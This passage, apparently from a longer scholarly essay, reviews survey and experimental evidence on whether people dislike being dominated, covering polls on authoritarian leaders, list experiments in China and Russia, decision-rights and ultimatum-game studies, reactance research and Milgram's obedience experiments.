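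In two American polls, only a minority favoured leaders who rule with little accountability or consultation. EconoTimes' *Ipsos Poll Finds 18% of U.S. Adults Favor Authoritarian Rule* (2026) describes a survey whose respondents first read a definition of authoritarian government, in which leaders had little accountability, no set time limit and control of government institutions. Eighteen per cent favoured it. Verasight's *Three-quarters most support a leader who weighs everyone's opinion* (2026) reports a poll that offered Americans several kinds of leader. Only 2 per cent chose one who decides without consulting others.

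| Source | What respondents judged | Where and when | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHSN | Strong leader who need not bother with parliament and elections | World Values Survey, 2005–2009 | 38% of those with an opinion |
| Pew Research Center | Strong leader free of parliament and courts | 24 countries, 2023 | 26% (median) |
| Malephane and colleagues | President who decides everything, with no elections or parliament | 38 African countries, 2024–2025 | 16% (average) |
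| EconoTimes | Leaders with little accountability and no time limit | United States, 2026 | 18% |
| Verasight | Leader who decides alone | United States, 2026 | 2% |

The table doesn't isolate the effect of question wording, because its rows cover different countries and years. The last figure is also weak evidence of an aversion to domination. Verasight's respondents overwhelmingly preferred a leader who takes everyone's opinion into account, but a king could do that and still decide as he liked, just as the considerate master of Pettit's contented slave could.

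### What supporters expect the leader to do

People who approve of an unchecked leader may not expect the leader to dominate them. They may want the leader to use the power on other people, such as political opponents or an unpopular minority, or to protect them from somebody nearer, such as a gang, a corrupt official or a violent neighbour. Or they may be happy to take orders themselves. Only this last kind of support would show that a person doesn't mind being dominated.

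The most useful data for separating these readings come from asking the same question before and after a change of leader. Good Authority's *More Republicans now support "strong leaders" who "bend the rules"* (2026) uses Vanderbilt University's AmericasBarometer survey, which asked Americans about a strong leader who bends the rules to get things done. In 2023, with Joe Biden in office, Democrats were more favourable to such a leader than Republicans were. By 2025 Donald Trump was president, and Republican support had risen by about 34 points to 58 per cent.

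So roughly three-fifths of the Republican support in 2025 was new since 2023. People content to be dominated would have had less reason to care which side the leader was on. Most of the new supporters probably expected Trump to bend the rules in their favour, though he may have persuaded some to change their minds about presidential power. A similar shift among Democrats under a future Democratic president would strengthen the first explanation.

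Pew found that people in Brazil who favoured rule by a strong leader or the military were about twice as likely as others to want to replace President Lula da Silva or other governing officials. In Kenya, too, they were more likely to want a complete change of leadership. These people were very unlikely to be expressing a general readiness to obey whoever was in charge. Few people anywhere wanted autocracy enough to bring it up themselves. When Pew asked an open question about how to improve democracy, the share who proposed replacing it with something else reached 1 per cent only in Greece, Israel and Spain.

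El Salvador best supports the idea that people accept strong leaders in exchange for protection. Gangs there extorted money from shopkeepers and bus drivers for years, until President Nayib Bukele's government jailed tens of thousands of people under emergency powers. In *Support for Democracy—but also Strongmen—Is Rising in Latin America* (Americas Quarterly, 2026), the political scientist Noam Lupu reports that 8 per cent of Salvadorans had recently been victims of crime, the lowest rate in the hemisphere. Bukele's 83 per cent approval rating was the highest. Salvadorans were also the most willing in the region to let an elected president sideline the opposition, the courts and minority rights.

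They seem to know what they have given up. Most of them think that the country's last authoritarian regime respected civil liberties more than the present government does. A shopkeeper who used to pay a gang every week was already dominated, by people nearby who could have him killed. He may dislike domination as much as anyone and still think he is less dominated now. But he has also helped to create a power that he may be unable to remove, which should alarm someone with a strong aversion to unchecked power as such.

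An experiment described in *Highly dominant individuals are endorsed as leaders* (Hedrih, 2023) supports the idea that people sometimes want a dominant leader to control those around them. When there was serious conflict inside the group, participants endorsed leaders who tended to punish others, but they did not when there was little conflict.

People may also accept less control over their rulers in exchange for material security. The AmericasBarometer asked people in 20 countries to choose between a system that guarantees fair elections and one that guarantees income and basic services. In Haiti 84 per cent chose elections, as did 77 per cent in Peru, but only 46 per cent in the United States and 35 per cent in Canada. If poverty made people give up control, Haitians should have been the most willing to do so. Perhaps people who have lived without reliable elections know better what they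 would be giving up, or perhaps Haitians did not believe that any government would pay them the income.

### How fear and inequality change the answers

If people turn to strong leaders for protection, they should want them more in times of danger. *Cross-cultural evidence that intergroup conflict heightens preferences for dominant leaders* (Laustsen, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 5,008 people in 25 countries. Each participant imagined one of three situations: a country at war, a country at peace with friendly neighbours, or simply an election for a new leader. They then looked at ten pairs of faces and chose who in each pair should lead the country. Each pair showed the same person twice, but the researchers had used software to make one face look slightly more dominant.

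Participants who imagined a war chose the dominant face 54 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who imagined only an election and 42 per cent for those who imagined peace. Without a threat, people leaned away from leaders who looked dominant. Imagining a war narrowly reversed this preference, raising the dominant face's share by 8 percentage points over the election alone.

Imagining war rather than peace had a statistically clear effect on the choice of leader in 19 of the 25 countries. The effect was weaker in four others and absent in Nigeria and Russia. Most samples were students or other volunteers who were easy to reach online, so they are weak evidence of how much support dominant-looking leaders have in any country. They are better evidence of the effect of imagining a war, because the researchers assigned the three situations at random. Even so, choosing a square-jawed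 face does not mean agreeing to unchecked power, since a president who looks like that may still govern under a constitution.

Laustsen and colleagues also measured two attitudes that help distinguish wanting protection from wanting to dominate others. Social dominance orientation is a preference for some groups to stand above others. High scorers agree, for example, that some groups are inferior. Right-wing authoritarianism combines deference to authority with harshness towards people who break rules, and psychologists connect it with seeing the world as dangerous. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants averaged 0.30 for social dominance orientation and 0.38 for right-wing authoritarianism, so most rejected group hierarchy, at least in their survey answers.

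Participants with the highest possible score for authoritarianism were 14 percentage points more likely to choose a dominant face than those with the lowest. For social dominance orientation, the difference was 9 percentage points. The gap between the two attitudes was much larger when participants rated the traits they wanted in a leader. These results suggest that both kinds of supporter exist and that those who feel threatened matter more. However, the comparison is biased toward authoritarianism, because one statement on that scale calls for a harder line on crime, and anyone who agrees with it is likely to want a tough leader too.

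Economic inequality is also associated with wanting a strong leader. Sprong, Jetten and colleagues (2019), in *Our Country Needs a Strong Leader Right Now*, surveyed 6,112 students in 28 countries. Students in more unequal countries wanted a strong leader more, and so did students who believed their country was unequal, whatever the official figures. The researchers propose that inequality makes people feel that society is breaking down, which sociologists call anomie, and that people then look for somebody to restore order. The data supported this explanation for perceived inequality but not for the official measure.

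In the same study, the official measure of inequality was closely correlated with the murder rate (0.82). Sprong and colleagues controlled for the murder rate, but with so few countries it is hard to tell whether inequality or violence makes people want a strong leader. They also ran two small experiments, and their explanation is more believable because greater inequality increased the wish for a strong leader in both. *Materialist and Post-Materialist Concerns and the Wish for a Strong Leader* found, among 5,741 people in 27 countries, that the wish was stronger where democracy was weaker, partly because people there worried more about material needs.

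The main difficulty with these surveys is their wording. Sprong and colleagues asked students how much they agreed with statements such as "We need strong leadership in order to overcome societies' difficulties". The average answer was 5.25 out of 7, but someone who firmly believes in independent courts could agree with every statement. Sprong and colleagues also cite a 2018 Ipsos poll with a harsher item. Across 25 countries, 52 per cent of people agreed that fixing their country required a strong leader willing to break the rules, and only 21 per cent disagreed.

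### What people value, and how they feel about bosses

Questions about leaders mix a person's wish for freedom with views on crime, the economy and the present government. Research on values tries to get closer to what people want in general. The Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz gave people a long list of values, each with a short explanation, and asked how important each was as a guiding principle in their lives. He grouped the values into ten types, three of which bear on domination:

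- self-direction, which covers independence, freedom and choosing one's own goals
- conformity, which covers obedience, politeness and honouring parents
- power, which covers wealth, authority and control over other people

In *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (2001), Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared the values of fairly representative samples from 13 nations, schoolteachers from 56 and students from 54. The order of importance was much the same nearly everywhere. Self-direction, benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) were the three most important values, conformity was in the middle, and power was among the three least important. In 83 per cent of the samples, the ranking had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the common order.

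The high ranking of self-direction is among the best survey evidence for the claim, because it comes from so many countries and does not depend on who is in office. But it shows that people want autonomy, in the sense of running their own lives. Most of them would presumably dislike a master who stopped them from doing so, though they might not object to one who left them alone.

The low ranking of power is a problem for Boehm's view that people everywhere would like to dominate others if they could. The wish may be weaker than he supposes, but it is at least as likely that people hide it, since few admire a person who says that commanding others is a guiding principle of his life. A !Kung hunter who has killed a large animal similarly plays down his success by saying that he saw hardly anything.

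Another line of research concerns power distance, which the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede defined as the extent to which less powerful people expect and accept an unequal distribution of power. Hofstede used questionnaires that employees of the computer company IBM had filled in around 1970. Malaysia came out highest, with 104 points, and Austria lowest, with 11. Readers often take a high score to mean that people are comfortable with being ordered about, but the formula in *Culture's Consequences* (1980) gives a different impression:

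power distance = 135 − 25*a* + *b* − *c*

Here *a* is the average answer to a question about how often employees are afraid to disagree with their managers, on a scale from 1 (very often) to 5 (very seldom). *b* is the percentage of employees who see their own boss as autocratic or paternalistic, and *c* is the percentage who would prefer a boss who consults them before deciding.

If a company's managers become more frightening and the average answer on fear falls from 4 to 2, the score rises by 50 points, even if nobody's preferences have changed. That is more than half the distance between Austria and Malaysia. Only *c* measures what employees want, and one version of the questionnaire also let them choose a boss who accepts the majority's decision. Employees who preferred that to a consulting boss raised the score, although they object to a boss's power more than most. The index therefore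 measures fairly well how much domination people experience at work, but it measures poorly how much they mind it.

In the GLOBE project, a later study of about 17,000 middle managers in some 60 societies, managers rated both how power was distributed and how it should be. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers mean more concentrated power and unquestioning obedience, they put the actual level at about 5.2 on average and the ideal at about 2.8. The ideal was lower than the actual level in every society. Robbert Maseland and André van Hoorn argued in 2009 that such answers measure whether people want more or less of something given what they already have, rather than how highly they value it. That is a good reason not to rank societies by their ideals, but it doesn't undermine the finding that managers in every society wanted power to be less concentrated. A bigger limitation is that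 middle managers have subordinates of their own and may have been thinking mainly about the people above them.

### Do the disadvantaged defend the system?

System justification theory, which the psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994, is the theory most directly opposed to a universal aversion to being dominated. It holds that people have a psychological need to see their society as fair, even when it works against them. The strongest form of the theory says this need is greatest among the most disadvantaged. A poor person who depends on a system that treats him badly faces a painful contradiction, and can ease it by deciding that the system is right. Being dominated would then itself lead people to accept domination, much as La Boétie thought they came to accept it through custom.

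In 2003 Jost and colleagues published evidence from American surveys for the strong form. People with low incomes were more likely than others to support limits on criticism of the government and to think that large differences in pay were necessary. Poorer Latinos trusted government officials more than richer Latinos did.

*Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?* (Brandt, 2013) tested whether this was a general pattern by combining data from two long-running American surveys and the World Values Survey, for a total of 151,794 people. If the strong form were right, people of low status would trust government and other institutions more than people of high status do. On average, the relationship was usually the reverse or practically zero. There was also no good evidence that the predicted effect appeared in more unequal countries or in countries with more civil liberties. FORRT's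 *Social inequality and the reduction of ideological dissonance*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records Brandt's test as a failed replication of the 2003 study.

Later work mostly agrees with him. *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries* found, among 12,788 people in 30 countries, that those who placed themselves higher in society saw it as more legitimate, though the pattern varied. *The Meaning and Role of Ideology in System Justification and Resistance* (2013) suggests why earlier researchers may have been misled. Americans of every status endorsed ideals such as equal opportunity, but mainly as a description of how things should be. Those of low status were more likely to notice that reality fell short, to be dissatisfied with the American system and to want less hierarchy. An interviewer who heard a poor man praise hard work and fair rewards might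 wrongly conclude that he thought his own wages were fair.

Defenders of the theory reply that it doesn't require the poor to be more loyal than the rich, only that they defend the system more than their interests would predict. This is reasonable but harder to test, because someone has to decide how much loyalty those interests would justify. A near-zero relationship between status and trust also needs explaining. If the disadvantaged resented their position as much as a universal aversion to domination suggests, they might be expected to trust institutions much less than the privileged do, and in many of Brandt's comparisons they did not.

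Some of that trust may have little to do with submission. A tenant may support the national government because only its courts restrain his landlord. Poorer people who favour more authority are not always defending the existing order, either. In Pew's survey, people with lower incomes were more accepting of an unchecked leader in 11 of the 24 countries, and in most of those countries such a leader would have meant a change of system.

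### List experiments

All these results depend on people telling interviewers the truth, which is doubtful where the government might be listening. Even in the mostly freer countries that Afrobarometer surveys, 28 per cent of people thought it likely that the powerful could find out how they had voted. Preference falsification, Kuran's term for misrepresenting one's views under social pressure, could inflate a ruler's support in surveys as it does in public.

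A list experiment lets people give an answer that nobody can trace to them. Suppose a pollster wants to know how many citizens of a dictatorship support the government. She divides 1,000 people at random into two groups of 500. People in one group see three harmless statements, such as "I follow football", and tell her only how many of them are true. People in the other group see the same three statements and a fourth, "I support the government". If the averages are 1.7 and 2.3, then

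estimated support = 2.3 − 1.7 = 0.6, or 60 per cent

Because the groups were divided at random, they should agree with the other three statements at similar rates, so the extra 0.6 must come from the fourth. This means about 60 per cent of people support the government, and the pollster learns this without learning what any individual thinks. If 85 per cent say they support the government when she asks them directly, about 25 per cent of the population may be claiming support they don't feel.

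Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). When asked directly, more than 90 per cent of respondents said they supported the Chinese Communist Party. The list estimates were between 50 and 70 per cent, and the researchers regard even this as an upper limit, because some people may not have trusted the lists either. The list estimates also suggest that fear of repression keeps about 40 per cent of citizens from joining protests against the regime. In an earlier online survey, Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019) used four standard questions about support for the Chinese government. On all four, direct answers showed about 25 percentage points more support than the list estimates.

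In Russia in 2015, by contrast, few people seemed to be lying about supporting Vladimir Putin. For *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017), Timothy Frye and three colleagues ran list experiments in the year after Russia annexed Crimea, when Putin's approval rating was well above 80 per cent. They estimated his true support at about 80 per cent. The same team repeated the experiments between 2020 and 2022 and found larger gaps between the two figures, but subtitled their 2023 article "a cautionary note" because they could not be sure that concealment explained the gaps.

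One reason for caution is that people may lose count. If those who see the longer list undercount by a tenth of an item on average, true support of 70 per cent will look like 60 per cent, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that people are hiding their opposition. Frye and colleagues checked for this with placebo lists about matters that nobody had reason to conceal, and those estimates were also somewhat low. Careless answers can evidently also produce a small positive estimate when the true figure is zero. In an American study of electoral fraud, about as many people seemed to admit through a list to being abducted by aliens as to voting under someone else's name.

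Lists also fail to protect people to whom none of the four statements applies. They would have to answer "none", which reveals that they do not support the government. If they say "one" to be safe, the estimate of support goes up. Researchers try to avoid this by choosing the harmless statements so that at least one is true for almost everybody.

The method is also imprecise. With 500 people in each group and typical variation in their answers, the margin of error in the example is about 12 points either way, compared with about 2 points for a direct question to all 1,000. A gap of 25 points is therefore meaningful, but a gap of 7 might be chance. Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor (2020) compared list experiments with direct questions across many subjects and found that the typical difference was under 10 points. The differences in the Chinese results are unusually large,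 so people probably did conceal their views, though the exact figure is uncertain.

People who hide their views in such surveys are hiding opposition to a particular government, which they may oppose because of high prices or a lost job rather than because nobody can remove it. If the lists are roughly right, half or more of the Chinese respondents sincerely supported a party they could not vote out, and about four in five Russians sincerely supported a president who faced no serious check. That support is just as hard to interpret, because both governments control most of the news and these people formed their opinions largely from what their rulers let them hear.

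## Experiments on control, unfair offers and obedience

Laboratory experiments come closer than list experiments to testing whether people would mind a good ruler whom nobody could remove. A list experiment can show only how many people secretly oppose a government. In the laboratory, the experimenter decides who has power over whom, sets the payoff for each outcome, and observes whether people will give up money to keep someone else from deciding for them. If they will, they dislike something other than losing money. However, nobody in these experiments has a real master, the sums are small, and most participants are students.

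### The hidden costs of control

In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld paired students in Zurich. One student, the agent, received 120 points and could pass any number of them to the other, the principal, who got two points for each one passed. The principal could either impose a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the version of the experiment, or leave the agent free to choose. Each agent said in advance how many points he would pass in each case.

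The agents did not behave as selfish agents would. A selfish agent would pass nothing if left free and the minimum if controlled, so a principal who expected selfishness would always impose the minimum.

| Minimum the principal could impose | Average passed by agents left free | Average passed by agents under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 |

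An agent who meant to pass 25 points lost nothing when the principal required 5, but many such agents cut their transfer anyway. Most principals seem to have expected this, because about three-quarters of them chose not to impose a minimum of 5 or 10.

Agents objected to the principal's decision more than to the restriction. They passed more when the experimenters set the minimum than when a principal chose to impose it. The hidden cost also disappears when the same minimum binds both players. People who dislike being under another person's power would behave this way, since a rule that applies to everyone puts nobody in charge. So would people who are offended by distrust, which is the reason many of Falk and Kosfeld's agents gave.

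Another weakness of the experiment as a test of aversion is that an agent who protested by passing fewer points also kept more for himself. The effect is also less reliable than the first results suggested. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the experiment four times and reported in 2012 that the hidden costs of control were real but usually too small to leave the principal worse off for using it.

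### What a decision right is worth

It is hard to measure how much people value control for its own sake, because someone who keeps control of a decision may just expect to make it better than anyone else would. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz separated these two motives in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), an experiment with Swiss participants.

A principal and an agent each choose between two risky projects, one better for the principal and the other better for the agent. They also choose how much effort to put in, which costs money and sets the chance of success. The principal then names the lowest effort from the agent at which she would hand over the decision, the point where keeping control and giving it up should be equally attractive to her. Later, without telling her, the experimenters turn these two options into plain lotteries and ask how much money she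 would accept in place of each.

Suppose that by keeping control she has an even chance of 195 points or 75, and that she would give it up for a 40 per cent chance of 190 points and a 60 per cent chance of 100. If she values the first lottery at 140 points and the second at 160, then

value of control itself = 160 − 140 = 20 points

She demanded an extra 20 points before she would let the agent decide, so control must have been worth that much to her. Bartling and colleagues found that the lotteries people demanded for giving up control were worth about 17 per cent more on average than the ones they had when they kept it. In a close replication, Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023) got almost the same results for individuals and found no overall difference between individuals and teams.

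This premium could come from at least three motives. The principal might dislike having another person's decision affect her, she might enjoy deciding for someone else, or she might want to carry out her own plan. Only the first resembles a dislike of domination. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated the three by changing who the agent was. In one version the agent was a person. In another it was a computer program that chose its effort at random. In the last, the same program made the decisions, but a person who had no say received the agent's earnings. They call the motives independence, power and self-reliance, and reasoned as follows:

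value with a human agent = independence + power + self-reliance

value with a program and a passive person = power + self-reliance

value with a program alone = self-reliance

Subtracting one line from another gives an estimate of each motive. The experiment's 274 principals were all students in France or Japan, and 89 per cent of them put a positive value on control.

| Motive | France (points) | Japan (points) |
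|---|---|---|
| Independence | −1.1 | −12.1 |
| Power | 5.9 | −9.5 |
| Self-reliance | 36.5 | 40.9 |

Only the figures for self-reliance are clearly different from zero. Students were just as reluctant to hand a decision to a machine as to a person, which counts against reading their reluctance as a dislike of being under somebody's power. However, each version had only 41 to 58 principals in each country, so the experiment could have missed a modest wish for independence. The agent also couldn't do much to the principal, who had set the terms on which the agent would get the decision.

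Neri and Rommeswinkel, in *Freedom, Power and Interference*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with 244 participants in Cologne. One player in each pair bid for the right to pick a card. If he won, he saw which card paid him more and took it. If he lost, the other player picked without knowing which card paid the bidder more, so the bidder had an even chance of the high or low payment. When the payments were 75 and 25 points, winning raised his expected earnings from 50 to 75, so a player who cared only about average earnings would bid 25. The experimenters also had each player choose between lotteries with similar prizes, to tell how much of a higher bid came from a dislike of risk.

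In one version, a player who won the bidding found only one card, the good one. He had nothing to choose and no influence over the other player's payment, so his bid bought him only freedom from the other player's choice. Neri and Rommeswinkel found that people valued this freedom from interference more than being able to choose, and found no taste for power. They conclude that people want decision rights because "they dislike others interfering in their outcomes". This motive is much closer to an aversion to domination, but only 62 people took part in this version, and only half of them were bidders.

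Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because their principals had already made a plan, and wanting to carry it out could have displaced any concern about the other person. The bidders in Cologne had no plan yet because they did not know which card they would want. Someone who resents a boss for disrupting his plans may therefore not object to having a boss before he has made any.

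A simpler experiment gives some support to each side. In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp recruited 1,422 people online from around the world. They first found two lotteries that each participant liked equally, then asked how much the participant would pay, or would need to be paid, to pick one in person instead of letting someone else pick. Because the participant liked both lotteries equally, the other person's choice could do no harm.

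About 54 per cent of participants were willing to pay to choose for themselves, giving up 14 per cent of the lottery's expected value on average. Another 19 per cent did not care. The remaining 27 per cent would pay to have someone else choose, giving up 9 per cent on average. When the alternative was a coin toss instead of a person, the average value of choosing fell by half. So roughly half of that value seems to have come from preventing another person from making the decision.

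This experiment may be the closest any has come to testing the case of the slave with the kindly master. Over half of the participants objected, at least mildly, to a power that could not hurt them. But more than a quarter preferred not to have the choice, and in other tasks the balance can shift further in that direction. When people choose between a lottery already picked for them and a pair of lotteries from which they must pick one, the average person would pay to avoid the extra choice, and only about 41 per cent put a positive value on it.

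Whether people want power for its own sake is equally unsettled. Ferreira and colleagues found no sign that they do, and neither did Neri and Rommeswinkel. But Elena Pikulina and Chloe Tergiman reported in *Preferences for Power* (2020) that a sizeable share of their participants would give up money to determine someone else's earnings. Boehm's view that people everywhere would like to dominate others requires some people to want power for its own sake, though it could hold with fewer of them than he supposed.

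### Refusing a low offer

Experimenters have run the ultimatum game in far more societies. A proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide it as proposed, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. Students in industrial countries usually offer between 40 and 50 per cent, and often refuse offers below 20 per cent.

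Joseph Henrich and a team of anthropologists and economists played the game in 15 small-scale societies and published the full results in 2005. Average offers ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga made many low offers and refused only one. The Hadza offered about a third on average and refused roughly a quarter of all offers. In a second round, on 15 populations that included some wage earners and American students, people in every population were more likely to refuse low offers than equal ones. But in five populations fewer than 15 per cent would refuse an offer of 10 per cent, while in four others more than 60 per cent would.

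The most unusual results came from the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, who often refused offers of more than half. Henrich and colleagues explain that anyone who accepts a gift there must repay it when the giver chooses, and that unpaid debts put the receiver in a subordinate position. A wish for equal shares could explain refusing 70 per cent, since the responder would end up with more than the proposer, but it is unlikely that anyone would give up so much for equality. Reluctance to be in someone's debt explains the refusals better, and it is close to a dislike of being in someone's power.

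Toshio Yamagishi, a Japanese psychologist, argued that responders elsewhere have a similar reason. In work published in 2009, he and his colleagues used a variant called the impunity game, in which a responder who refuses gets nothing, while the proposer still keeps his share. Between 30 and 40 per cent of responders still refused unfair offers, compared with 60 to 70 per cent in the ordinary game. They refused at a similar rate when the proposer would never find out.

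The standard fairness theory cannot explain this. In a well-known version by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, a person who has less than someone else gets

satisfaction = own money − α × (*other's money* − *own money*)

where α measures how much the person minds being behind. Take an offer of 2 coins out of 10 and an α of 0.5. Accepting gives 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, and refusing in the ultimatum game gives 0, so the responder refuses. In the impunity game, refusing leaves the proposer with 8 coins and the responder with none, which gives 0 − 0.5 × 8 = −4. The responder should accept, and the same is true for any positive α, because refusing only makes the gap larger.

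Spite also fails to explain refusals in the impunity game, since a refusal does not hurt the proposer. It may well explain part of the difference between the two games, because twice as many people refuse when the proposer loses money too, but so may a principled wish to punish unfairness. Yamagishi and colleagues tested for the wish to punish in a 2012 article and found that people who refused low offers were no more generous, trusting or cooperative than others in other games. From these results and from what participants said afterwards, the researchers concluded that refusing is an unspoken strategy for avoiding an inferior status.

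That reading fits an experiment Sally Blount published in 1995, in which Americans divided ten dollars. The smallest offer they would accept averaged about $2.90 if it came from a person who would keep the rest, but about $1.20 if it was set by chance.

Having inferior status is different from being dominated. Responders in the ultimatum game have a veto, which strongly checks the proposer's power, and they may be refusing to rank below someone rather than refusing to be at his mercy. Niko Kolodny, Pettit's opponent, could cite the result as readily as Pettit could. The Machiguenga are a problem for both readings, unless they saw a small gift from a stranger as luck rather than a slight.

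### The Hadza give-and-take game

In the ultimatum game, a responder can only accept or destroy what another person offers. Foragers seldom divide food this way, because a hungry neighbour usually asks for a share or takes one. Smith and colleagues therefore designed a game with no responder. In private, they showed each of 117 Hadza adults an amount of food for the participant and another for someone else in the camp. Participants sometimes started with more than the other person and sometimes with less, and they could move food in either direction.

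Of the participants who started with more, 40.9 per cent gave some away and 30 per cent took even more. Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought* (2026) reports that 58.8 per cent of those who started with less took food, and that many took more than they needed to make the shares equal. The most common choice overall was to take everything. Men and younger people were more likely to share when they had more. Participants who had spent more time among farmers and traders were more willing than others to accept having less.

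These choices are strong evidence against equality as a private motive, at least among the Hadza. They share food every day but mostly do not equalise when nobody is watching, so something else must keep the sharing going. Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes, one of the researchers, thinks it is demands. People soon tell a man with a large pile of food that he has a lot and should hand some over, and when everyone does this, shares come out roughly equal. When the researchers combined the results from both starting positions, equality appeared only where people who had less could take.

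The game cannot show that the Hadza level one another because they dislike being dominated. It gave each participant complete power over another person's food, and no one a chance to resist such power. Most participants were willing to use it for their own benefit, as Boehm would expect. About two in five of those who began with less took nothing, though there was no penalty for taking food and the other person could not object, so whatever the Hadza feel about having less than others, they do not always act on it.

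### Reactance and the need for autonomy

Reactance is the urge to resist an order because it is an order. The American psychologist Jack Brehm, who named it, proposed in 1966 that people feel an unpleasant arousal when a freedom they believe they have is threatened, and that this arousal drives them to restore it. A typical sign is that an option becomes more attractive once someone has taken it away.

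James Pennebaker and Deborah Sanders tested the idea in the toilets of an American university in 1976. They put up signs that either politely asked people not to write graffiti or forbade it outright, signed by either a police chief or a minor groundskeeping official. The harshest sign with the most powerful signature attracted the most graffiti. Since every sign asked for the same thing, the people writing graffiti were reacting to the command and to the person who gave it. But the experiment could only count marks on the wall, and a few annoyed students may have made most of them.

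People feel reactance only over freedoms they believed they had. A servant who has never expected to choose his own work has no freedom to defend when his master assigns it. Brehm's theory therefore predicts more resistance to new domination than to old. La Boétie similarly thought that people born into servitude obey without regret. Culture also seems to affect which freedoms people defend. Eva Jonas and colleagues found in 2009 that people from individualist backgrounds reacted more strongly to threats to their personal freedom, and people from collectivist backgrounds to threats to the freedom of their group.

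Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, who developed self-determination theory, make the broader claim that people everywhere need autonomy, competence and good relationships to flourish. By autonomy they mean that a person endorses what he or she is doing, which is different from independence. A daughter who follows her parents' career advice because she trusts their judgement is acting autonomously, but she might not be if she defied them only to impress her friends.

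Critics replied that the need for autonomy looked very American. Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama argued in 1991 that people in East Asia tend to understand themselves through their relationships, so adjusting to others may satisfy them as much as choosing does. Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (1999) gave word puzzles to children aged seven to nine in San Francisco. Children of European descent did best when they had picked the puzzle themselves, while children of Asian descent did best when they believed their mothers had picked it.

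*Let your preference be your guide* (Savani, Markus and Conner, 2008) found a similar contrast between India and North America. Indian participants formed preferences just as quickly, but they took longer to choose, were less likely to choose what they liked best, and cared less about expressing their preferences through their choices. The researchers connect this with an ideal of responding to what the important people in one's life want, even if it means restraining oneself.

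Defenders of the theory have two good answers. First, such findings are about independence, and people can willingly defer to a mother or a family. Iyengar and Lepper's own results support this, because the Asian American children accepted a choice made by someone they trusted but did worst when a stranger had chosen for them. Second, autonomy as Deci and Ryan define it correlates with well-being in both the East and the West. Valery Chirkov and colleagues (2003) found this among students in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States, whether the customs they followed were individualist or collectivist. A 2018 meta-analysis by Shi Yu and colleagues, covering 36 samples from the United States and East Asia, put the correlation at about 0.46 and found no reliable difference between the regions. The Japanese students in the decision-rights experiment valued carrying out their own decisions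 at least as highly as the French did.

Most of this evidence comes from people rating their own autonomy and happiness, and a cheerful person may rate both highly. Even if the theory is right, it does not establish an aversion to domination. A slave who sincerely endorsed his kind master's wishes would have autonomy on Deci and Ryan's definition, but he would still be dominated on Pettit's. The research does suggest that people in many cultures suffer when others make them act against their own judgement, which is the weaker form of the aversion, a dislike of what masters do.

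### Milgram's obedience experiments

In 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale University that they were helping with research on memory. An experimenter instructed each of them to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, with the shocks rising from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, and the other man was an actor. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 men (65 per cent) continued to 450 volts.

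Later researchers got similar figures in many places. Thomas Blass, who reviewed the replications, put the average obedience rate at 61 per cent in the United States and 66 per cent in other countries, including Jordan, India, Germany and South Africa. Results ranged from 28 per cent in an Australian experiment to 91 per cent in an American one. In 2009 Jerry Burger repeated the procedure in California but stopped at 150 volts, when the victim first demands to be let out. Seventy per cent of his participants were ready to go on, compared with 82.5 per cent of Milgram's. Dariusz Doliński and colleagues used a shorter scale in Poland and reported in 2017 that 72 of 80 people had pressed the last button.

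Participants in Milgram's experiments obeyed much less under some conditions, although many readers conclude from the experiments that people are naturally obedient. Obedience fell to about 20 per cent when the experimenter left the room and gave his instructions by telephone, and some participants told him they were raising the voltage when they were giving the mildest shock. This resembles the covert resistance James Scott described in a Malaysian village. When two other apparent volunteers refused to continue, only 10 per cent of participants obeyed to the end, which is roughly what one would expect from Kuran's model.

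The experimenter also had a script for anyone who hesitated. He began with "Please continue", then said that the experiment required them to continue, then that it was absolutely essential, and finally, "You have no other choice, you must go on." Only the last is plainly an order. Burger and two colleagues reviewed the recordings of his replication and found that participants complied less with each successive prompt and that nobody continued after the fourth.

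People who heard the fourth prompt had already resisted three others, so they may have been the most stubborn to begin with. Alexander Haslam, Stephen Reicher and Megan Birney avoided this problem in a 2014 study by giving each participant only one kind of prompt. They used a milder task, in which participants had to pick insulting words to describe increasingly likeable groups of people. The direct order was again the least effective prompt, and an appeal to the needs of the research was the most effective.

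Haslam and Reicher call their explanation engaged followership. They think that Milgram's volunteers continued because they believed in the scientific project and saw the experimenter as its representative, and that an order undermined their sense of partnership. If so, the volunteers were cooperating more than submitting, and the experiment shows how far people will go for a leader whose cause they share. It also suggests that a ruler might avoid provoking reactance by giving reasons instead of commands.

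Some researchers question this account. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz studied interviews that Milgram's staff recorded right after the sessions. Obedient participants mostly said they had trusted the experimenter not to let anyone come to harm, and few mentioned a commitment to science. Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) reanalysed an unpublished report from Milgram's laboratory and found that participants who fully believed the victim was in pain were more likely to stop. Others point out that the experimenter often departed from his script and pressed participants much harder than Milgram admitted, so some may have felt coerced.

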